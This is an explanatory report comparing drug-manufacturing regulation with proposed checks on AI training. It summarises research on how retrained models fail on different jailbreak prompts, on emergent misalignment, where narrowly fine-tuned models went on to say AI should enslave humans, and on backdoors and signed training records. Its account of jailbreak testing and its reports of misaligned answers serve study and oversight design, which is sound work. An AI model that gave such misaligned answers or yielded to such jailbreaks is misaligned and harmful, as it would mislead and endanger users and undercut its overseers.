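An insider exposed Ranbaxy's fraud and inspectors then confirmed much of it, but enforcement still took years. FDA blocked imports from two of the company's factories in 2008 and from a third, at Mohali, only in September 2013 (Drug Discovery News, *The element of surprise*). The case doesn't show how common such fraud is, but it does show that a large company could deceive an experienced regulator for a long time. An AI agreement would also have to account for the possibility of forged training records.

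### Valsartan and an impurity nobody looked for

Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company, makes the active ingredient of the blood-pressure drug valsartan. Around 2012 it changed one step of the process to improve the yield. The change involved no adulterant, and regulators accepted it.

The new step used the solvent dimethylformamide, which contains or breaks down into small amounts of dimethylamine. The company then added sodium nitrite to destroy leftover azide, a toxic reagent. Under acidic conditions, nitrite reacts with dimethylamine to form N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), a probable human carcinogen.

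Routine tests covered the impurities the company expected, and NDMA was not among them, so batches met their specification for about six years. In 2018 a customer noticed an unexplained signal in a laboratory test and asked about it. Huahai identified the substance as NDMA, and recalls followed in more than 20 countries.

FDA estimated that if 8,000 people had taken the highest dose from the affected batches every day for four years, there would be about one extra case of cancer among them over their lifetimes. Doctors would be unlikely to notice an effect that small and slow, and it would be unlikely to show up in an adverse event database.

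Later discoveries suggest that the problem extended beyond one careless manufacturer. Schulman and Kellermann report that a private laboratory found high levels of nitrosamines, the family of chemicals that includes NDMA, in several other medicines, among them the diabetes drug metformin. In another set of tests, 7 of 15 versions of methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder, exceeded the FDA's safety threshold.

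The valsartan batches complied with the existing specification, so stricter enforcement of it would not have helped. The company and the regulators needed to ask what the new chemicals could turn into. Changes to AI training can also have effects that nobody thought to test for. The valsartan case is still encouraging, because once chemists knew about the reaction, regulators could require manufacturers everywhere to check for it.

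### Cough syrup and a basic test that companies skipped

Diethylene glycol, the poison in the 1937 sulfanilamide elixir, still kills children. In 2022, syrups contaminated with it or the related compound ethylene glycol caused deaths in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. The World Health Organization counted more than 300 deaths, mostly among children under five. Indian companies made the syrups sold in The Gambia and Uzbekistan, and Indonesian companies made those sold in Indonesia.

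Both chemicals resemble propylene glycol, a harmless but more expensive solvent used in syrups. A trader can sell either one as propylene glycol, and a manufacturer that trusts the label will put poison in its syrup. An Indonesian court jailed executives of Afi Farma, a manufacturer that had relied on its supplier's certificates.

Regulators had known about this hazard for decades, and standard laboratory tests detect it. If the companies had properly tested the solvent before using it, or had tested even one bottle from each batch afterwards, they would almost certainly have found the problem.

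Indonesia's regulator had belonged to PIC/S since 2012, so membership did not guarantee that every domestic manufacturer carried out a basic safety test, even after the country's inspectorate had been audited. One failure can't show whether such deaths are rarer in member countries, and the other two outbreaks involved syrups from a country outside the scheme.

India responded by requiring that, from June 2023, government laboratories test cough syrup before export. In September and October 2025, more than 20 children died in central India after taking Coldrif, a cough syrup from a small company in Tamil Nadu. The state's laboratory found that it was 48.6% diethylene glycol, nearly 500 times the usual limit of 0.1%. Coldrif was for the domestic market, so the export rule did not apply. An AI agreement that covered only models released abroad would similarly miss models that a country kept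 for its own use.

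## What happens when the same AI training procedure is run again

A drug company repeats its process for every batch it sells, so differences between batches reach patients. An AI developer usually runs its full training procedure once, then copies the resulting weights to every machine that runs the model. Separate training runs can produce different models, but all copies from one run are identical.

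For people who use a single model, this is mostly an advantage over medicines. It becomes a problem when somebody treats one good model as proof that the procedure works, for example when a company in another country plans to follow the same steps or the developer wants to train a successor the same way. An agreement on training procedures would depend on that inference, and researchers can test the inference by running a procedure more than once.

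### The same data, trained again

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It started from 75 small base models, each with 1 billion weights, that other researchers had released. The models came from 25 data recipes, each a collection of training text with its own sources and filtering. Each recipe had three pretraining runs, which differed only in the random seed.

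Chang and colleagues put each base model through the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds, which gave them 150 finished models. They tested every model on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to help with something harmful that it would normally refuse. They collected 20 answers to each prompt and used another model, the judge, to label each answer as a refusal or not. This gave each model 3,212 failure rates, one per prompt.

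If two models tend to fail on the same prompts, their lists will be strongly correlated. A correlation of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. But with only 20 answers per prompt, random variation lowers the correlation below 1 even for two identical models. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided the raw correlation by √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂), where *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists. They estimated each reliability by comparing half of that model's answers with the other half. If the raw correlation were 0.77 and both reliabilities were 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.77 / 0.95 = 0.81.

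| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same data and same seed, but pretrained again | 0.844 (one recipe only) |
| Same data, different pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Different data | 0.779 |

Changing only the post-training seed made almost no difference to which prompts got through. A new pretraining run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of these effects was the same in all 25 recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the pretraining seed, but the seed's effect was about five times as large.

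A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because almost any model refuses the crudest requests and complies with the strongest jailbreaks. The raw overlap shows the difference more clearly. Of the prompts that get past one model at least nine times in ten, 75% also do so against another model built on the same base, compared with 61% against a model from a new pretraining run on the same data and 59% against one pretrained on different data.

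The judge made many mistakes, and making the same ones on similar models' answers could have made those models look more alike than they were. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model wrote each one. The gap between models that shared a pretraining run and models that didn't remained, though it was somewhat smaller by the researchers' labels (0.156) than by the judge's (0.203).

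Changing the safety data had a larger effect than changing the run. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in post-training with other public ones. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558. Most of the drop came from one family of test prompts, and the original safety data had included training examples for that family. The average failure rate measured by the judge also fell from 49% to 25%.

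This is mildly encouraging for an agreement, because a written procedure could specify the safety data. But runs differed from each other just as much with the new safety data as with the old. Two developers who used the same safety data could still produce models that fail on different prompts, so an inspector who knew one model's weaknesses would know only some of the other's.

### Fixing the seed does not fix the result

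Two training runs with the same seed, code and data can produce different weights, although in principle the weights should be identical. The chips that train large models do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary. The order slightly changes how the total is rounded, and these tiny differences grow over a long run.

Chang and colleagues retrained one of the base models twice with its original seed and exactly the same starting weights. After post-training, models from these runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For that recipe, models that shared a base model correlated at 0.985 and models from different seeds at 0.814, so reusing the seed closed only about 18% of that gap. The two reruns used the same hardware and software and still correlated at only 0.851 with each other, so a change of equipment doesn't explain the difference. In further runs, they matched only the starting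 weights or only the order of the data, and neither detectably improved agreement.

Even if a specification named the data, the code and the seed, it would therefore not determine which model the training produced. The result also complicates proposals to check a developer's account of its training by replaying parts of that training.

Two runs can have different weaknesses but almost the same loss, the usual measure of training progress. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) reports that repeated runs of small language models differed in average loss by a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, the unit of loss. That corresponds to a change of about 0.4% in the probability a model typically gives to the correct next piece of text.

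### How many runs it takes to validate a procedure

An agreement would be more likely to limit how often a model fails than to list the prompts it must refuse. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate to the data recipe, 32% to the base model within a recipe and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are rough, since the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

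Their figures make it possible to treat a training procedure like a drug process and ask how many runs would validate it. Among models from one recipe, the failure rate has a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points between base models, plus 2.1 points between post-training seeds. If a developer trains *b* base models and post-trains each one *s* times, the standard error of the recipe's average failure rate is

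SE = √(2.7²/*b* + 2.1²/(*bs*))

With one model of each kind this gives 3.4 points. Chang and colleagues, working from unrounded figures, report the following.

| Base models | Post-trained once | Post-trained twice | Post-trained four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Extrapolation from the same formula suggests that reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 12 base models. Repeating only the post-training is cheaper, but it cannot reduce the error below 2.7 points, because every copy inherits the peculiarities of the same base model.

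Suppose an agreement requires a training procedure whose models fail, on average, on at most 30% of a fixed set of test prompts. A developer trains one model, and it fails on 25%. That model is within the limit, but the 95% interval for the procedure's average runs from about 18% to 32%, so the developer hasn't shown that the procedure meets the limit. If three base models averaged 25%, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 29%, which would be enough to show it. Twelve models would narrow it to between 23% and 27%.

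Three is also the traditional number of validation batches for a drug, but three runs are enough here only because the standard error comes from 25 other recipes. A developer with only its own three runs would also have to estimate the spread from them. If they showed the same spread, the interval would be about 16% to 34%, and the developer would need five runs to get safely below the limit.

Repeating the procedure also doesn't make the next model any closer to the average. Even if the developer knew for certain that the average was 25%, about one model in 14 would still exceed 30%, so inspectors would still have to test each new model.

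Validation matters more for failures that are too rare or unexpected for tests to find, because inspectors would have to rely on the procedure instead. The experiment gives little reason for confidence that they could. Runs of the same procedure had fairly similar failure rates, but the prompts that caused failures varied a good deal.

Comparing two procedures is harder still. Chang and colleagues picked one model from each of two procedures and compared how often they failed. In 23% of these comparisons, the result was the opposite of the one from the full set of models. A government that tried each of two safety procedures only once could easily choose the worse one.

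Checking that a model doesn't refuse harmless requests would take even more runs, because base models trained with the same recipe differ more in this respect. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would require six base models, and reducing it to 1 point would require 19. In both cases, each base model would be post-trained twice.

All these figures are based on the judge's scores, and the judge counted too many answers as failures. It put the average failure rate at 53%, but an audit against human labels lowered that estimate to 28%. The number of runs would change with a better judge.

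### Who would pay for the repeats

Madaan and colleagues (2025), whose work Chang and colleagues cite, pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each that differed only in their starting weights. Each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip. Twelve runs would take about 180,000 hours, or more than 20 years on a single chip.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text, so one of the 1-billion-weight models, trained on 100 billion tokens, needed about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A frontier training run of 10²⁵ operations uses over 16,000 times as many.

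Drug companies can sell validation batches that pass, so they recover much of the cost of making them. A developer that trained the same frontier model 12 times would have 12 models of nearly equal ability but need only one. The repeat runs would also use computers that could have trained a better model. Developers are therefore unlikely to repeat full-scale runs voluntarily, and complying with a treaty that required it would be very expensive. Developers could afford to repeat small runs, or to repeat only the later stages of training on one base model.

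### Variation in the later stages

Repeating only the later stages of training would still be informative. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned two small models on two sets of ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety, and repeated each combination with five random seeds. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled.

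Fine-tuning weakened the model's safety in every combination, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same data and settings but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference comes from randomness in the answers, because the same model also scored differently when Fraser and colleagues tested it repeatedly.

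Results from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good outputs, can vary just as much between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward schemes, with three random seeds each, on a measure used to judge whether a model's stated reasoning drives its actions. Under one scheme, the three results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who ran it only once might have concluded that the effect was positive or negative, depending on the seed.

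Some properties are much more stable across runs than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds.

| Seed | Average score on reasoning tests | Answers not in the requested format | Reasoning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
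| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

All three runs taught the model to reason in Greek, but one scored much lower on the tests. The difference in scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had tried. They calculate that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs with different random seeds for each version. That figure is itself uncertain because it depends on a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from only three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

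An agreement would therefore need evidence of repeatability for each property it covered, because a developer could show that its procedure reliably teaches a model one habit without showing that it reliably teaches another.

### One model can answer the same question differently

Identical copies of a model can still give different answers, because most systems choose each word partly at random. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights on 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, at four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

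At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next word, so its answer to a given request should never change. Yet the judge's label changed for 5% to 12% of requests. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences on the chips and partly to the judge sometimes labeling similar answers differently. One of the models was least consistent on requests for copyrighted text, where it isn't obvious that a model should refuse. Its answers to requests about self-harm were very stable.

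Testers can deal with randomness in a model's answers by asking each question more often. But asking one model more questions reveals little about the next training run, just as testing another thousand tablets from one batch reveals little about the next batch. Researchers can easily confuse variation within a run with variation between runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which compares several ways of training a model using four or five runs of each, pools the scores from all the runs to calculate its main error bars. Its appendix acknowledges that this can understate the variation between runs, and repeats the comparison with one score per run.

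### Small changes to the data with broad effects

Running the same training procedure again can produce a different model. A small, deliberate change to the training data can also alter a model in ways nobody expected.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave harmful answers to harmless questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans and praising Nazi ideology. It gave such answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

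This effect is called emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developer and users want. The result surprised even researchers in the field. As with valsartan, a change made for a limited purpose had effects in areas nobody was checking.

The control experiments matter most for anyone writing a specification. Betley and colleagues trained another version of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Under a rule that described only the answers in the training data, the two datasets would have counted as the same.

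The largest replication is *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). They point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen because they gave interesting results, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 openly available models on secure and insecure code with two seeds each. Two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and another three did with only one.

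| Model | Size (billions of weights) | Extra misalignment, first seed | Extra misalignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Each number is the difference, on a 10-point scale, between the model trained on insecure code and the one trained on secure code. A developer that had trained any of the last three models only once, with the first seed, would probably have concluded that the change was harmless. The second seed gave the larger effect in all five models. This may be chance, or that seed may have put the examples in an unlucky order, but two seeds are too few to tell.

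Schreiber and Goldstein consider the problem avoidable. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, they could have prevented it by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the model was meant to learn. When they trained on reckless medical advice instead of code, however, all 12 models became misaligned, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping that much of the intended learning. Betley and colleagues had also doubted that early stopping would be enough, based on a different model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules for how fast the model learns during training, and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less misalignment.

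Zhang and colleagues also found the effect with answers written by people. Most earlier experiments used text generated by other models, so something odd in that text might have caused it. Zhang's team trained one model on the most popular answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and another on the least popular. Both models became more misaligned, and the unpopular answers had the larger effect.

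Newer work has also found the effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers 27% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 35% after bad financial advice, and 27% after bad sports advice. Filtering the pretraining data doesn't seem to prevent the effect. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Tice and colleagues tried four versions of the pretraining data, and the models trained on all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

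Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical about how robust the phenomenon is. They misaligned a model by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. It recovered after about 40 examples and seemed to resist a second attempt to misalign it. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

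In this case, the length of the answers determined whether a repair seemed to last, though few people would think to specify it in a safety procedure. Drug companies find out which settings are critical by experiment, and AI developers would have to do the same with less theory to guide them. Some of the critical settings may be features of the data that nobody has thought to measure.

### How far this applies to frontier models

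Chang and colleagues tested models that are tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear how their results change with size. They predicted that the gap between runs would shrink steadily as models grew. For the one recipe they tested at several sizes, the gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, so it fell overall but not steadily. Three points so close together can't support a projection to models thousands of times more expensive.

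Frontier developers also do much more post-training than Chang and colleagues, who left out the final reinforcement learning stages of the method they copied because those stages added no safety data. The large effect of changing the safety data suggests that more thorough safety training could make different runs behave more alike. But it might instead fix the common failures in every run and leave each run with its own rare ones. The standard error of 3.44 points comes from models that failed on about a quarter of the prompts, so it can't be applied to a model that fails once in a thousand.

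The evidence on other kinds of variation doesn't suggest that larger models avoid the problem. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found large differences between seeds at 35 billion weights. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, emergent misalignment was worse in larger models, and the only two models that showed it with both seeds had more than 200 billion weights. A developer that tested a change to its procedure on a small, cheap model could therefore miss an effect that appears at full scale.

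## How medicines regulators treat machine learning in their own field

Drug factories and medical devices already use models that learned their task from data. A factory can train one to spot cracked vials in camera images, and a hospital can use one to read scans. Retraining such a model, even on the same data, may change which mistakes it makes, as Chang and colleagues found for language models. European inspectors have responded with draft rules that focus on testing the finished model. The FDA, which regulates devices as well as drugs, goes further and will approve a retraining procedure in advance.

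### The draft European rules for factories

The European rules are in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft chapter on AI for the GMP guide that the EU and PIC/S share. It covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, which it calls critical applications. These models must be static, meaning their weights don't change once they are in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always give identical outputs.

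Under the draft, manufacturers should not use any other models for critical work. This rules out models that keep learning during use and all generative AI, including large language models (LLMs). Manufacturers may use generative AI for non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

A company that wants to use a permitted model first describes the model's task and the full range of inputs it will receive, including rare ones. The company divides these inputs into subgroups, for instance by type of defect or by factory. An expert in the process sets the acceptance criteria before testing begins. The model must do at least as well as the process it replaces, which assumes the company knows how well that process works. But most companies have never measured their staff's error rate, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical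 GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article in the trade press.

Suppose human inspectors catch 95% of defective vials, so a model must catch at least that share. To show with 95% confidence that it does, a company needs to test it on 59 defective vials if it catches them all, or 93 if it misses one. A company that wants the same assurance separately for cracks, loose particles and badly fitted stoppers needs at least 177 defective vials.

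The draft's strictest rules keep the test data independent. Developers who train the model must never have had access to these data, and the company must log everyone who opens or changes them. If a company has too few staff to enforce this separation, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who hasn't.

The company must also record how many times it has used the data for testing. In the example, a model that catches only 94% of defective vials has a 2.6% chance of passing the 59-vial test without a miss. If a developer tried 20 such models and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 41%. PIC/S addresses the same problem for drugs by expecting companies to list every validation batch, including the failures.

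Once the model is in use, the company monitors its performance and checks that the inputs still resemble those it was tested on. If the model, the surrounding system or the process changes, the company must retest the model or justify not doing so.

The draft annex says very little about how to train a model. PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) lists the quality of training data among the annex's main concerns, but the annex has two sections on test data and none on training data, though many commenters asked for one. The inspectors have mostly written a demanding release test rather than a procedure for training. Relying on a release test is more defensible for a model than for a drug, since all copies of a model are identical.

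### Why the drafters excluded generative models

Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who leads the drafting, explained the exclusion at a conference in December 2025. According to McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, he gave two main reasons. LLMs state falsehoods confidently, and their training pushes them to answer even when they lack the relevant information. Human review may not solve this, because people become less vigilant when most of what they check is correct.

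The drafters were then considering three options: keep the ban, allow LLMs in critical work under human oversight, or allow them with technical safeguards.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a case that supports Alstrup's worry about reviewers. The writer, a consultant, advised a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the severity of deviations. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. But when the company compared several months of results, it found that one site's deviations had always been rated medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, so it gave low ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

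The draft lets a company test a permitted model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, the person may have to check every output.

### What industry wanted instead

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the regulators to allow learning, probabilistic and generative models in critical work wherever a company could justify them with a risk assessment. It objected to the division between critical and non-critical uses because ICH's own risk guideline treats risk as a matter of degree. It also complained that the draft never defines "direct impact", although the scope of the whole annex depends on the term, and this complaint is hard to answer. McGhee reports that even reviewers at health authorities misunderstood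 the word "critical", and the drafters were thinking of replacing it.

ISPE also wanted the annex to state what companies must achieve but not how. For example, it accepted that test data must be independent but proposed deleting most of the detail on how to keep them independent. That would bring the annex closer to the ICH guidelines, which leave the method to the company. It would also make inspection harder, because an inspector can ask to see an access log but would have to take a bare claim of independence largely on trust.

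Companies sometimes want more detail, however. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked for templates, checklists and worked examples, according to EMA (2026). The regulators replied that very detailed rules might not be feasible because so much depends on context.

Drapeau instead objects that GMP has never required everything to be deterministic. Companies already validate tests that use living cells, whose results naturally vary, and rely on staff who don't make the same decision every day. In each case they measure the variation and keep it within limits. His objection is reasonable. Requiring determinism also fails to exclude the worst errors, since a deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time.

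### Still a draft at the end of 2026

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. Alstrup put the number of comments at 5,600, and EMA put it at about 1,300. The larger figure may include comments on two other chapters under consultation at the same time.

EMA has been reconsidering the exclusion since then. In May 2026 Brendan Cuddy, the EMA official who chairs the inspectors' working group, told Bioprocess Online (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, 2026) that the drafters would decide whether to judge models by their impact and how well a company can reduce the risks, instead of by whether they are deterministic. EMA then held a workshop with outside experts on 30 June and 1 July. The workshop questions, published in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, include how safeguards can stay effective when a company retrains the underlying model, and whether there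 are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and oversight would be enough.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. By June, EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) gave the date as early 2027. The text was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and PIC/S had not announced its adoption by mid-November. The exclusion of generative models is therefore still a proposal, and the regulators may soften it.

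### Approving a retraining procedure in advance

Retraining is a particular problem for makers of medical software because a company normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A model that reads scans may improve every time the company retrains it on data from more patients, but a review each time would be slow and expensive.

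The predetermined change control plan is FDA's solution. The company submits the plan together with the device, and FDA reviews both. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough that someone can check whether a later change was among them.
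2. A modification protocol, which sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release the update.
3. An impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of each modification and explains how the protocol keeps the risks under control.

A company that follows the plan can release the update without a new submission if the new version passes. It keeps the records in its own quality system, where inspectors can examine them. The changes must leave the device within its intended use, so a company couldn't use a plan for chest X-rays to start reading brain scans.

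*Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments* (Niazi, 2025) reports that regulators of drug factories similarly favour a model that is locked when the company validates it, with a predefined plan for updates. They are sceptical of models that learn continuously. FDA's device guidance is somewhat more permissive, because it allows, in principle, updates that the software makes automatically.

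An early example of a change control plan is the one for Caption Guidance, software that FDA authorised in February 2020, before the law mentioned such plans. The software helps a nurse or doctor take ultrasound images of the heart by showing how to move the probe and indicating when the picture is good enough. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Heart specialists judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the main pumping chamber in almost 99% of cases. FDA drew attention to the manufacturer's plan in 2021.

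The task suits this approach well because the software always works on the same organ, and specialists can judge whether an image is usable without knowing which version produced it. A manufacturer can therefore compare a retrained version directly with the old one. But the FDA's authorisation shows only that the agency found the plan acceptable beforehand, not that later updates went well.

### How this compares with pre-agreed changes to drugs

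These plans closely resemble the change protocols in ICH's Q12 guideline. In both, the company commits to the tests and the criteria for passing them before it knows how the change will turn out.

| | Drug change protocol under Q12 | Change control plan for an AI-enabled device |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | The change, the tests and the criteria for success | The modifications, the retraining and testing protocol, and the impact assessment |
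| If the tests succeed | Less paperwork or a shorter wait | No new submission |
| If the tests fail | Ordinary procedure for changes | Company keeps the old version or makes a new submission |
| Outer limit | No change that needs new clinical data on safety or efficacy | No change to the intended use |

The device plan gives the company more freedom, even though the effects of retraining are harder to predict. A drug company that changes one step of its process can often work out from chemistry which properties of the product the change might affect, although it can get this wrong, as happened with valsartan. Retraining can adjust every weight in the model at once, so it may alter the model's answers on inputs unrelated to the new data.

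The choice of test criteria therefore matters. Suppose a hospital model detects 95% of fractures on older scanners but only 70% on a new type, which is used for one patient in ten, so it detects 92.5% overall. The company retrains it with images from the new scanners, and it then detects 93% on the older scanners and 95% on the new ones. The overall rate rises to 93.2%, so a plan that checked only this figure would allow the update, even though the model now misses more fractures on the older scanners, which are used for nine patients in ten. A plan that also required no drop in the detection rate for any subgroup would block the update.

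Whether that decision is right depends on how one weighs the two groups of patients. With a predetermined plan, the company and FDA have to decide how to weigh them before either knows which patients will be worse off.

### Ten principles without a test

On 14 January 2026, the EU and US medicines regulators, EMA and FDA, jointly released ten principles for using AI to generate evidence about medicines, from laboratory research to manufacturing. They had collaborated for several months, according to FDA (2026).

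The principles are very general. One principle in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) is that AI should "align with ethical and human-centric values", and others are that it should have a well-defined context of use and follow best practices in model design. None comes with a number, a test or a criterion for passing, so an inspector could hardly find that a company had violated them, and two inspectors could easily disagree. EMA and FDA fairly describe them as a foundation for later standards.

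The next step for EMA and FDA is also modest. They are working on a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which they expected to publish in the last quarter of 2026. Regulators have discussed an ICH guideline on AI, but European guidance comes first, according to the June minutes. Rival governments should not expect to move from shared principles to a specification that inspectors can enforce any faster than EMA and FDA, which already rely on each other's factory inspections.

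### Narrow tasks and open-ended ones

Regulators have been willing to approve retraining procedures for narrow tasks where experts can judge whether the output is right, but have been most cautious about models that can produce almost any text. Randomness accounts for little of this difference, since developers can reduce it by lowering the model's sampling temperature.

Drapeau identifies deeper problems with applying the draft annex to LLMs. A drug company that buys access to an LLM usually can't inspect its training data, so it can't prove that the data didn't include the test questions. The model's explanation of an answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. The probability it gives to its next word doesn't measure whether a statement is true, so it is a poor basis for flagging doubtful answers. The supplier may also change the model without the drug company noticing.

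An AI developer that trains its own model has less trouble with the first and last of these problems, because it holds the training data and controls the weights. An agreement between states would apply to developers, so some of the obstacles that led inspectors to exclude LLMs from factories would be smaller. Developers would still have no reliable way to explain a model's answers or to tell when it is wrong.

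The range of inputs would also be hard to define. Both the draft annex and FDA's plans require the company to describe the intended use and test within it. A change control plan for a coding assistant could require thorough tests of the code it writes and still miss harmful answers to unrelated questions, like those Betley and colleagues found.

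## How anyone could check that an AI training procedure was followed

A drug inspector can read a factory's batch records, have a laboratory test the samples it kept, and watch the staff at work. An AI developer could likewise keep a signed record of its training, store the model's weights, and let outsiders into its offices. The training record could become better evidence than anything a drug factory has, because inspectors could check it by repeating a step of training almost exactly on a computer, which they can't do with part of a tablet batch.

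### Signed training records

These records rely on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing a single weight changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. A developer can publish a model's digest without revealing the model. An inspector who later receives a copy of the model can check it against the published digest.

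Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose attaching six kinds of signed claim to the digest.

| Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Data | Datasets, their versions, and how the developer sampled from them |
| Code | Training scripts, configuration and exact version |
| Environment | Software libraries and system image |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seeds and similar choices |
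| Hardware | Type of chip and driver versions |
| Run | Start and end times, and digests of the logs and output files |

The settings and hardware details would appear only as digests, which keeps part of the recipe private. Before an organisation used a model, an automatic gate would check the claims, then admit the model, block it or hold it for review. Tan and colleagues haven't tested this yet. They acknowledge that it can't reliably detect a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a rare trigger.

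A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the claim was true. Ranbaxy, for example, could have signed the stability test results it fabricated.

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer write the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains the model on the developer's behalf. The developer uploads the data, the starting model and the settings but can't run its own code on the machines, and the platform hashes all inputs and outputs. The platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and slowed training very little. However, it offers only a few fixed types of training for simple prediction tasks. Frontier developers write their own training code and change it often, so they would find such a platform very restrictive.

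### Replaying a few steps at random

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, let the developer use its own code and computers, but check parts of the record against the actual computation. Training consists of a long series of updates. Each one takes the current weights, a batch of data and the optimiser's state (running figures that help determine the next change), and produces new weights and a new state. A recording program runs alongside:

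1. Before training starts, it records digests of the starting weights and of the code for one update, plus a single-use number that identifies the run.
2. At each update, it records a digest of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state, before and after.
3. It adds a digest of the previous record to each new one and signs it with a key that it then discards. Anyone who later changes or removes a record breaks the chain.
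4. It calculates a random-looking number from the chain, including the fingerprints of the update just finished. If the number falls below a threshold, it selects that update for checking. Liu and Sharma checked 1% of updates.
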